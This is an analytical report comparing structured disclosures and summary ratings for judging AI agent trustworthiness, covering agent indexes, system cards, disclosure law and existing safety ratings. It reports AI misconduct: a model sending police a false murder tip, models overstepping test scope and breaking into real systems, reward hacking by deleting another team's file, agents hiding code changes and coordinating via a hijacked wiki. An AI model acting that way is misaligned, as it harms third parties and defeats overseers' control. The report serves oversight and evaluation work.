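# Should the trustworthiness of AI agents be reported as structured disclosures or summary ratings?

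## AI agents, the people who rely on them, and two ways of reporting

Structured disclosures and summary ratings are two ways of telling outsiders how trustworthy an AI agent is. A structured disclosure reports findings item by item in fixed fields, without an overall verdict, like the nutrition table on a packet of biscuits. A summary rating combines several findings into one grade, score or rank, like the letter that some countries put on the front of the same packet. The choice matters because people, companies and other software increasingly have to decide whether to rely on agents they cannot inspect.

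### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it take actions. For example, an agent can open a website and cancel a user's subscription, whereas a chatbot would only explain the steps.

Researchers have not settled on a stricter definition. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 widely used products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) included only systems with four properties. A system had to do most of a task without a person steering each step, pursue a broad goal by breaking it into smaller ones, change things in its surroundings instead of just conversing, and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. They also note that the difference matters for safety because agents can do harm directly, whereas chatbots often do harm when a person acts on their output.

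Most agents work in a loop. A person or company sets a task and adds instructions. The model, a trained network that produces text, proposes a step, such as opening a page or filling in a field. Engineers call this request a tool call. The software around the model runs the step if the permissions allow it and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next step. The agent's safety therefore depends on the model and also on which tools the agent can reach, what it may do without approval, what its instructions leave out, and whether anything checks an action before it takes effect.

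In *Safe, as They See It*, the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) compares an assistant that drafts an email for review with an agent that may send the email, open attachments and carry out instructions on connected systems. Both can run on the same model, but a user can quickly correct the assistant's draft, while the agent may send a mistake before anyone reviews it. Brinsa concludes that any approval should apply to a documented combination of model, permitted actions and protective controls.

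Settings can matter as much as permissions. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic admitted that several of its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a control the company has since added outside the model. It is a classifier, a program that sorts actions into suspect and harmless, and it checks for attempts to escape a test. If it flags one, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Two agents that use the same model differ considerably in safety if only one has this classifier.

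### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia Police Department website. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic had assigned the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, and one of those pages had a tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area at the time, and asked the police to get in touch.

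Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the page contained no description of a suspect and that the model left the name and contact fields empty. Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, open accounts, buy things, enter personal data or send anything destructive. Anthropic later said that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

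The tip went to spam, for reasons the police did not explain, and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic noticed it on 28 September, ten weeks later, and told the police on 7 October. The department called the delay "unacceptable".

It is hard to attribute the false tip to one component. The model invented a sighting, and a better model might not have submitted sample text to a murder tip line. But the instructions also had a gap, the agent had live internet access and permission to submit forms, and nobody was watching closely enough to catch the submission that week. Anthropic's remedies address several of these problems. Bot Mutiny reported that Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations and built tooling that, in Anthropic's tests, blocked all the cases the company had described. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports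 that the company is also changing how it trains its models.

The episode was one of several. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended action, including running commands on someone else's server through a software flaw and accessing data that required a fee. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". In the case of the tip, it thought the model had only been producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. That may well be right, and it bears on what kind of flaw the model has, but it would have made no difference to a detective with a false lead.

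### Trustworthiness, trust and the qualities people mean

An AI agent is trustworthy to the extent that it behaves as the people who depend on it need it to, while trust is an attitude those people have towards it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychological research, distinguishes both from trusting behaviour, which is what people actually do. The three often diverge. Some people report that they trust an AI system but do not use it. In one cross-cultural study that the review cites, people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but changed their judgements about as much in response to advice from either.

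So a report fails if it makes people more confident in a bad agent. A good report brings people's trust into line with the agent's trustworthiness, which sometimes means lowering their trust.

Everett and colleagues note that some philosophers object that nobody can properly trust a machine, only rely on it as one relies on a chair. The term "relying party" avoids that dispute. It means anyone who must decide whether to trust an agent in the practical sense: a user, a company that deploys the agent, a website it visits, an insurer, a regulator or another agent.

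When relying parties ask whether an agent is trustworthy, they usually mean some mixture of six qualities. Reliability means doing the job correctly and consistently. Resistance to hidden instructions means not obeying text that an attacker plants in a web page or email so that the agent will read it as an order. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection. Refusal of harmful requests means declining when the agent's own user asks for help with, for example, a fraud. Privacy concerns how the agent handles the information it sees while doing the job.

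The other two qualities matter more for agents than they did for chatbots. An agent reports on its own work, so its user depends on it to be honest about what it finished. Anthropic has collected case studies of agents altering records and hiding a change to code. An agent should also keep within the assigned task. Anthropic calls much of the trouble it reported in October "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping.

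An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another. Every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward has had a perfect score on Anthropic's test of whether a model will use blackmail when that serves its goals, according to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*. Yet Haiku 4.5 is also the model that sent the false tip. Developers also group these qualities differently from users. A system card is the document in which a developer reports how it tested a model or agent and what it found. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025) has assessments of safeguards, autonomous work, "reward hacking" (finding shortcuts to complete tests) and help with dangerous weapons. A user who wants to know about privacy has to work out where to look.

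### Four forms of report

Reports on these qualities vary in detail. A structured disclosure is the most detailed, followed by a profile, which is a short set of separate scores, one for each quality. A summary rating combines the scores into one verdict. Certification is the coarsest kind of rating because it gives only a pass or fail against a stated standard.

A real test result illustrates how the two ways of reporting differ. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran on the model Claude Mythos 5. AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic deploys with its general release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of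 the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The disclosure entry below uses these facts, but the score, the grade and the certifier's decision are invented for illustration.

| Form | What the reader would see |
|---|---|
| Structured disclosure | Model: Claude Mythos 5. Tester: UK AI Security Institute. Task: retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Internet access: on. Cyber safeguards: off. Runs: 43. Runs with actions outside the scope of the test: 9. Outside parties affected: yes. |
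| Profile | Keeping within the assigned task: 2 out of 5, next to separate scores for reliability, privacy and the other qualities. |
| Summary rating | Overall safety: C. |
| Certification | Not certified. |

A reader of the disclosure can work out that the model overstepped in 21% of runs. They can also see that there were only 43 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. They can see that the safeguards were off and give the result less weight when judging an agent that has them on. Someone who sees only the C can't judge how uncertain the result is or adjust it for safeguards. The certifier's decision depends heavily on the standard. If the standard covers only agents with their safeguards running, this test does not count, and the same model might pass. Readers can look up the standard behind a certificate, though, which they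 can't do for some letter grades.

Brinsa recounts that Anthropic and the institute each replayed the worst of these runs. In Anthropic's replays, its newer models started the attack between 0 and 13% of the time, compared with 83% for Mythos 5, and Anthropic doubted that the newer models were behaving better merely because they recognised a test. The institute was less sure, because in its own evaluations the newer models mentioned being evaluated far more often. A disclosure can report both interpretations, whereas a rater, the organisation that issues a rating, has to settle on one of them, or on something in between, before it can issue a letter grade.

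### Three relying parties

The rest of this report uses three imaginary relying parties as test cases. They differ in what they could lose and in how long they have to decide.

The first is a person who has an agent draft emails. She reads each draft before sending it, so she will catch most of the clumsy or mistaken ones. She cannot see what happens while the agent reads her inbox, where a stranger's message might contain a hidden instruction to copy her bank correspondence to another address. She needs to know whether the agent can send anything without her, where the contents of her mail go, and how often hidden instructions succeed. She will spend a few minutes on these questions, probably on the day she signs up.

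Another user is a firm whose agent pays invoices. Errors cost the firm money, and they add up. An agent that handles 99.5% of invoices correctly will get ten wrong in a month of 2,000. The firm needs error rates on work like its own, results for forged invoices that contain hidden instructions, and some evidence that the agent does not report a payment as checked when it has skipped the check. It also needs to know which version of the model was tested and with which permissions, because it can infer little about an agent that releases payments from a test of one that only prepares them. The firm has accountants and perhaps a security team, and it can question the developer before signing anything.

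The third is a shop whose website must decide whether to serve a visiting agent. The shop did not choose this agent and has no contract with its developer. It may not know that the visitor is an agent, since Staufer and colleagues found that most of the agents in their index do not disclose by default, to users or third parties, that they are AI. The shop needs to know who or what is visiting and on whose behalf, and then how the agent treats outsiders. It might just buy the shoes, or it might invent details to get through a form or look for a flaw when the checkout refuses its card. Software will decide whether to serve the agent, because the answer has to come within a second or so.

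The Philadelphia police were in the same position as the shop. They had not chosen Claude Haiku 4.5, and they did not know it had visited until Anthropic contacted them.

### The question

Pressure for some form of outside assessment has grown with the incidents of 2026. Brinsa reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called in October for a certification process that keeps up with the technology. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, quoted in Bot Mutiny, said that Anthropic's disclosure underlined the need for independent verification. An outside tester can publish forty findings or a single letter grade, so independent checking still leaves open which of these should reach the email user, the firm and the shop.

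The case for structured disclosure is that an agent's safety depends on its permissions, its settings and its task. The same findings can justify letting an agent draft emails and rule out letting it pay invoices, so readers need the findings to judge their own use. A single grade replaces the reader's priorities with the rater's, and it gives developers one score to aim for, even if raising it doesn't make the agent safer.

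The case for a summary rating is that most people who rely on AI agents have neither the time nor the training to turn forty findings into a decision. Without one, they will go by the brand or by nothing, and even a rough grade would steer them away from the worst agents. Buyers can also compare grades at a glance, so a poor grade loses the developer sales and gives it a reason to fix problems that it could otherwise leave deep in a long report.

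## Structured disclosure: what it contains and what developers leave out

A buyer who wants findings rather than a grade could start from the form that Staufer and colleagues created for the 2025 AI Agent Index. They tried to fill in all 45 fields for each of 30 agents and mostly succeeded, except in the safety section.

### The 45 fields

Four of the fields record why a product qualified for the index, such as how often people search for it. Eight describe the product, including its price, release date and advertised use. Eight more cover the company's legal form, its terms of service, any safety framework it follows and the security standards it claims to meet.

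Another eight fields cover technical design. The most useful are the observation space, meaning what the agent can read, and the action space, meaning what it can change. The firm with the invoice agent would check these first to see whether the agent can release a payment or only prepare one. Five fields on autonomy and control record which actions need approval, how much of the agent's work the user can watch, and how to stop it. They also place the agent on a scale from L1, where the user makes the decisions, to L5, where the user can only observe.

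The shop's questions come under "ecosystem interaction", which has four fields. They cover whether the agent tells people it is an AI, whether a website can verify its identity, which technical standards it supports, and whether it obeys robots.txt, a file listing the pages on a site that automated visitors should not access.

The last eight fields concern safety: technical guardrails, sandboxing (running the agent in a sealed-off environment), the kinds of risk the developer assessed, the results of its own safety tests, third-party testing, benchmark results, bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) and known incidents.

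### A filled entry

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, has one of the most complete entries. The table shows a shortened selection from that entry, with all eight safety fields at the end. The entry describes the product as of the end of 2025.

| Field | Entry for Claude Code |
|---|---|
| Model | Any Claude model. The default depends on the subscription. |
| What it can read and change | Files, the command line and connected outside tools |
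| Autonomy | L1 to L4. With auto-approve on, it can take several steps without asking. |
| Approval | Needed to run commands, edit files or read files outside the starting folder |
| Stopping | The user can pause or stop it at any time. |
| Identification to websites | Gives a Claude name in its web requests, but Anthropic publishes no fixed internet addresses |
| Guardrails | Training to refuse malicious instructions, filters for untrusted content, read-only by default |
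| Sandboxing | Optional limits on file and network access. It can write only in the starting folder and its subfolders. |
| Risks evaluated | The Opus 4.5 system card has a section on agentic misuse. |
| Internal safety results | The same section |
| Third-party testing | A Gray Swan benchmark of attacks on agents, reported in the same system card |
| Benchmark performance | See the same system card. |
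| Bug bounty | Yes |
| Known incidents | An "AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign" |

The entry describes the agent's design well but gives little information about results. Four of the eight safety fields point to a document about a model, Claude Opus 4.5, rather than the agent, and none of them gives a number. A reader learns that someone attacked the agent with hidden instructions, but not how often the attacks worked. Across the index, filled fields average 14 words, which is enough to tell a careful buyer which document to open next but seldom enough to make a decision.

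### What developers leave out

Staufer and colleagues used only public information and ran no tests. Seven specialists each covered a set of fields for all 30 agents, so the same person judged the same question for every product. A second person checked each entry. The researchers sent the companies drafts in December 2025 and gave them four weeks to make corrections. Only 23% responded, and only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

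The researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, or 17%. Of those gaps, 135 were among the 240 safety fields, so more than half of the safety information was missing, compared with about 8% of everything else. Developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and the researchers found no information on third-party testing for 23 agents. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (2025), also found ample information about what agents can do and little about safety.

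Only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count may be too high, because Claude Code's entry relies on a model's system card, and elsewhere in the paper Staufer and colleagues describe ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as the only two agents with a dedicated one. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer says that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the underlying model.

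*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues for assessing the whole system instead, and cites a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A specially written email could make the assistant expose sensitive data without the user clicking anything.

Developers' newer reports contain more about agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on hidden instructions, respecting restrictions and unintended communication between agents, as well as evaluations by two outside organisations. It is still a report on a model, though, and runs to more than 70 pages. If another company builds an invoice agent on GPT-6 Astra, the system card won't include that company's permissions or approval rules.

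The widest gap in the index is between Claude Code, with information in all eight safety fields, and Manus, a general-purpose agent with information in one. These counts measure how many fields have information, not how safe the agents are. One of Claude Code's eight entries describes an espionage campaign. Manus is also on the index's list of agents with reported incidents or security concerns, so the only public safety information about it was apparently a report of a problem. Its developer may have run thorough tests and published nothing. Staufer and colleagues mark such fields "None found" and reserve "None" for cases where they could confirm that something did not exist.

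Products for businesses had the highest share of empty safety fields, at 66%, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. Many of these products are kits that customers use to build their own agents, and their developers tend to leave the guardrails to the customer. HubSpot, for example, had a security firm attack its Breeze agents but published neither the methods nor the results. The shop would also have trouble identifying most agents. Only seven of the 30 had stable public identifiers that a website could check, and six imitated an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a website could verify where they came from.

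### Disclosure by outsiders

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, says companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products, according to the institute's *AI giants work hand in hand with the Pentagon, contracts reveal*. An outside tester can fill in some of the fields that developers leave empty.

Developers sometimes invite outside testers to examine a model before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes three weeks of work on biological risks before OpenAI released the model in November. An early version, with OpenAI's separate filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request. The model had refused throughout when the full safeguards were on. Readers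 need the results without the filters to judge the model itself, and the results with full safeguards to judge what customers would use.

The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. It covers many more models, with 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. Gray Swan writes the tests, keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data, and publishes the results for each model. The front page lists the results test by test and gives no overall score.

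The results suggest why an overall score would be hard to defend. In one scenario of the tracker's reward-hacking test, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space cheated by deleting a large file another team was using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. But Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting hidden instructions, so the shop and the email user could reasonably prefer different models.

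Disclosures by outside evaluators also have gaps. Gray Swan had 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra but only eight for Gemini 4 Neon, and it had run the reward-hacking test on only 20 models. Its estimates are also too imprecise for small differences to mean much. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%. The reports cover models in Gray Swan's test environments, not finished products with a particular customer's permissions.

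Gray Swan also has ties to the companies it tests. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but its *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises private testing and safety training to developers. The company is also preparing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models appear in the tracker. None of this shows that the results are biased, and publishing them test by test makes any favouritism easier to spot than a single grade would.

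### Why silence ought to count against a developer

A well-known argument holds that developers can be expected to disclose voluntarily. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, reasoned that good firms will disclose and that buyers will then think the worst of firms that don't.

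Suppose five developers each have one agent, and the agents' true safety scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If nobody publishes a score, buyers assume the average, which is 3, so the developers with a 4 and a 5 do better by publishing. Buyers then know that any unpublished score is 1, 2 or 3, and they assume 2, so the developer with a 3 publishes. Buyers now assume 1.5, and the developer with a 2 publishes as well. Only the worst agent's score is still unpublished, and buyers can work out that it is 1. Economists call this unravelling.

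In the 2025 index, 25 of the 30 agents lacked safety results. If unravelling had worked, only the least safe agents would have lacked them. The unravelling argument depends on several premises, and most of them are doubtful for AI agents.

One condition is that buyers are sceptical enough of silence. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in the laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or stay silent. A second player then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for an accurate guess, while the first player earned more for a high one. Players reported high numbers and tended to hide low ones. Many guessers guessed too high when the first player stayed silent, so the first player earned more by hiding a low number. Guessers became more sceptical after repeated feedback on their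 guesses, but the email user may get none, since she may never find out that her agent leaked a message.

The argument also depends on buyers knowing that there is something to disclose. The guessers in the experiment knew that the other player had seen a number. But few people who sign up for an agent have eight safety fields in mind, and nobody can notice a missing report on an incident they have never heard of. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before the public did.

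Treating a developer's silence as a sign of a bad result assumes that the developer knows how safe its agent is. A company that builds on someone else's model may not know, and a business customer can then change the agent's permissions again. If a developer might not have tested its agent, its silence is weaker evidence of a bad result. This also gives the developer a reason not to test, because it can't be accused of hiding a result that doesn't exist.

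The example also assumes that all buyers rank agents the same way, preferring a 5 to a 4. Real agents have several qualities, and a developer can publish only the flattering ones. Developers had published capability benchmarks for nine agents in the index, often without any safety results alongside them. A buyer impressed by the benchmarks may not ask about the missing safety results.

Testing costs money, details of a weakness can help attackers, and a buyer can't easily repeat a developer's tests. The simple version of the theory leaves out these problems because it assumes that disclosures are free and always true.

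The firm with the invoice agent can make some of these premises true for itself. Because it can withhold a contract, it can send the developer a list of questions and treat every blank as a bad answer. The email user has no such leverage, and the shop has no contact with the developer, so disclosure to them depends mostly on public rules.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the main disclosure laws in Europe and the United States are written for models. They reach agents only in part.

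Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information about the models to businesses that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each of these powerful models. They publish only a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

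The Act does have rules for AI systems, which include agents. Systems that deal directly with people must make clear that they are AI, unless it is obvious. That should help someone who receives a message from an agent, but probably not the shop, because the agent deals with its website rather than a person. The Act's much fuller information duties apply to high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. They usually wouldn't apply to an agent that drafts emails or pays invoices.

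California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, to publish a report with each new model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, including any role outside evaluators played. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Harms such as a false murder tip or a month of wrongly paid invoices fall far below this threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

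If a company builds an agent on another company's model, neither state's law will usually require it to publish a safety report. The laws therefore require the least disclosure for business products built on other companies' models, where Staufer and colleagues found the most gaps.

### The price of a false statement

Developers who do publish can face legal action for false or misleading claims. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims about any product. In 2025 it accused the company Workado of advertising an AI-text detector as 98% accurate when independent testing had found it to be 53% accurate.

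The FTC can also compare what companies say in public with what they know. In September 2025 it opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test for harm to children. The FTC accused nobody of wrongdoing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading" protections for different ages. Both actions concern chatbots, but the same legal theory would cover a company that called its agent safe when its own tests showed otherwise.

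The theory of disclosure assumes that published claims are true, and this pressure helps make them so. It may also make developers less candid. A sentence such as "the agent obeyed 4% of hidden instructions in our tests" is useful to a buyer, but after an accident it is also evidence that the developer knew about the weakness. A cautious lawyer might prefer to leave the number out, or not to commission the test. Omitting a fact is usually safer in court than making a false claim, though the omission can itself be deceptive if it makes the rest of the disclosure misleading.

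It's hard to tell how strong this effect is. Anthropic's October report on its models' unintended actions suggests that fear of lawsuits doesn't stop every developer from disclosing problems. Legal caution can also make a report longer without making it more informative. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's latest system card, Mowshowitz (2026) says that many things have to be in such a document "in case something goes wrong" but look exactly as expected. An exception like California's for honest mistakes seems sensible, and lawmakers could extend it to developers who publish unflattering test results.

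### Mandatory reports can be thin too

Medical devices show what may happen if governments require reports without specifying what fields they must contain. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary for each device it clears, including those that use AI. In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) searched summaries from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on six principles: fairness, universality (working across hospitals and equipment), traceability, usability, robustness and explainability.

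Of the 519 summaries the researchers analysed, 24.7% had no evidence on any of the six, and none had evidence on all of them. Evidence on robustness appeared in 57.6%, but evidence on traceability in only 8.3% and on explainability in 3.5%. The overall share with no evidence is probably higher, because the researchers had already excluded 586 of the original 1,105 summaries for lacking relevant evidence. If those count as reporting nothing, the share rises to about 65%.

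These figures describe what the public summaries report, not the devices themselves. The FDA sees more than it publishes, so a manufacturer may have done a test that the summary leaves out. The six principles come from an international group of researchers, and the FDA doesn't require manufacturers to report against them. This is a fair defence of the manufacturers, but a hospital still has little information about whether a device works equally well for all its patients.

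The year of clearance made no significant difference to whether a summary covered at least three of the principles. The share of summaries with evidence on fairness rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025, while the share with evidence on usability fell from 36.2% to 16.2%. A rule for AI agents that required only "a safety report" could easily lead to the same drift in what developers cover. Omissions would be much easier to see if the rule required the success rate of hidden instructions, along with the agent's permissions and the number of attempts.

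## Summary ratings: how existing AI safety grades are made

A rater has to decide whether to rate a company, a model or a finished agent, which evidence to use, and how to turn that evidence into one verdict. A structured disclosure leaves these choices to its reader. Someone also has to do the rating and pay for it. The organisations behind six current ratings made these choices very differently, and most of them do not rate agents.

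### Rating a company

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies rather than their products. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes an edition twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Only four are benchmark scores for the companies' models. Most of the others concern how a company behaves, such as whether it lets outsiders test a model before release, how well it protects whistleblowers, and whether it has a strategy for controlling far more capable AI.

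The evidence came from public documents up to 3 June and from a survey the institute sent to the companies. Seven AI researchers and governance experts, all volunteers, gave every company a grade from A to F in each domain. Each expert decided how much each indicator should count. The institute then averaged their grades on the American university scale, where an A+ is worth 4.3 and an F is worth 0. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or a split between Bs and Ds.

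Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and Mistral came last with 0.33, an F. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got Cs, while xAI and DeepSeek also failed. Even Anthropic got only a D+ for "existential safety", which covers preventing AI from causing a catastrophe that humanity could not recover from.

The five companies that answered the survey took the first five places. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer, and the experts can give them credit for more when they do. Answering also counts directly, as one of the ten indicators on information sharing. So the grade partly measures disclosure, and a company that tests thoroughly but publishes little will do badly. That seems fair if the company publishes little because it has something to hide, but it can have other reasons.

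A company can do well on model tests and still get a poor grade. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) lists the scores behind one indicator in the previous edition, a safety benchmark with a maximum score of 1. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 0.79 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74, but the institute gave Google DeepMind a C overall and Alibaba Cloud a D-. Its main complaints about Alibaba in 2026 are that the company has no published safety framework and no clear channel for whistleblowers. These are reasonable criticisms of a company, but they do little to help the email user decide which model to let into her inbox.

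### Rating a model

RiskRubric grades individual AI models, which are closer to what a buyer chooses. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a nonprofit cybersecurity association, launched it in September 2025 with three security companies. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) describes six "pillars": transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. Each assessment includes more than 1,000 prompts that test reliability, more than 200 designed to make the model misbehave, and a review of the developer's documentation. A formula combines the results into a score from 0 to 100 and a grade from A to F, with a separate result for each pillar.

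According to the Cloud Security Alliance and Noma Security's *RiskRubric.ai Now Generally Available as the First-Ever AI Model Risk Leaderboard* (2025), the ratings are free to read and covered more than 150 models at launch. Noma Security, which sells AI security software, supplied the technical core of the testing system. The Cloud Security Alliance expects security teams to consider more than the letter grade. For instance, it suggests adding monitoring to a model with a low transparency score.

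In June 2026 the CSA announced a revision that would extend RiskRubric to agents. In *RiskRubric Updates*, Catteddu (2026) argues that companies now deploy models together with agents and outside tools, so testing the model alone misses much of what an attacker could exploit. The new version would also rate Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, programs that give agents access to tools and data through a common standard.

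The revision drops the "Reputation" pillar because it mixed up a vendor's track record with the behaviour of its model. The replacement, "Excessive Agency", covers whether a system stays within its scope. PointGuard AI describes failures such as abusing privileges, drifting from the assigned goal and acting without authorisation. The new pillar would make up 16% of the score, the same as privacy, while security would still count most at 20%. This looks like a clear improvement for agents, because the old formula had no pillar for the kind of overreach that Anthropic reported in October.

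The CSA also wants several firms to do the testing instead of one. The first three are Deloitte Italy, PointGuard AI and Tumeryk. Each must keep its raw results for audit, get stable scores when it repeats a test, and disclose when it is rating its own product or an affiliate's. A new confidence index would depend on how many firms contributed to a score. Readers could then see when a grade rests on one firm's work, but firms with similar tests could still miss the same flaw. The testers also have a stake in the system. PointGuard AI helped define how to evaluate MCP servers, and Tumeryk sells RiskRubric assessments, according to CIO Influence.

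The CSA planned to launch the new platform in the third quarter of 2026, but as of early December there was no clear public sign that it had. It is also unclear whether the first release will cover agents. Catteddu includes them, but Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces RiskRubric V2 as the Next Key Milestone* (2026), a press release from the same day, lists only MCP servers as a new addition.

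The newest model rating is much narrower. *Toward a safer future* (2026), from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a Safety Index on 1 December that covers 56 models. The index combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether a model still refuses when the user tries common tricks. The tests pair harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subject, so a test might pair a request to write a scam email with a request for help spotting one. The score combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals. If the score counted only refusals, a model that refused everything would rank first.

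Artificial Analysis chose to start with harms that almost everyone condemns, such as child abuse and help with weapons of mass destruction. It left out bias, manipulation and privacy because the right response often depends on judgement or context. Malicious tool calls are also planned for later. The company introduces the index by citing recent incidents in which models did harm while resourcefully pursuing a goal, but the index doesn't measure this behaviour. The Philadelphia incident began with a request to make up example tasks and carry them out, which no model would have had an obvious reason to refuse.

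The nonprofit FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four models only by how much an attacker would have to spend to get past their safeguards reliably and obtain help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked highest, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro and then Grok 4.5. The safeguards include filters and monitors as well as the model's own training, so the ranking reflects more than the model itself. FAR.AI warns that a high rank does not certify a model as secure, because its researchers tried only some of the existing attacks.

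### Rating an agent

Two raters come closer to addressing the question that the invoice firm and the shop face. Arena, a company that grew out of a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, is best known for ranking models by users' votes. On 3 December 2026 it published a preview of an agent safety ranking. The Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 describes the preview in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026).

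Arena searched 180,000 real conversations and took 735 requests that a model ought to refuse, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. It gave each request five times to each of 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models had tools and worked in a sandbox without internet access, and other AI models judged whether they had actually helped.

On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small did best, at 3.6%, and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash did worst, at 44.2%. When Arena counted a request as successful if any of the five attempts worked, the average rose to 28.8% and MiniMax's figure to 68.3%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, MiniMax's figure would have been about 95%. The model must therefore be fairly consistent about which requests it accepts, though it sometimes accepts a request that it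 refused on another attempt.

Arena also found that models that began by using a tool complied in 26.9% of runs, compared with 2.1% for those that began with a written reply. A model that is going to comply may be more likely to start work right away, so this doesn't show that making a model write first would make it safer. In 29.5% of cases, the model took an action before refusing. A test that checked only the final reply would have counted these as refusals, even though an agent with access to real accounts might already have done some damage.

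The ranking leaves out closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which Arena has not yet tested but plans to. Like Gray Swan, Arena tests models in its own environment rather than testing finished products.

Adversa AI's *AIRQ* (2026) announced a report in June that ranks more than 100 AI agents, along with an open-source framework for scoring their risks. The company calls this the first independent security rating for such agents. It may well be independent of the agents' developers, but Adversa is an AI security vendor, and buyers who worry about a low score are potential customers.

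| Rating | What it rates | Evidence | How the evidence becomes a verdict | Who issues it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
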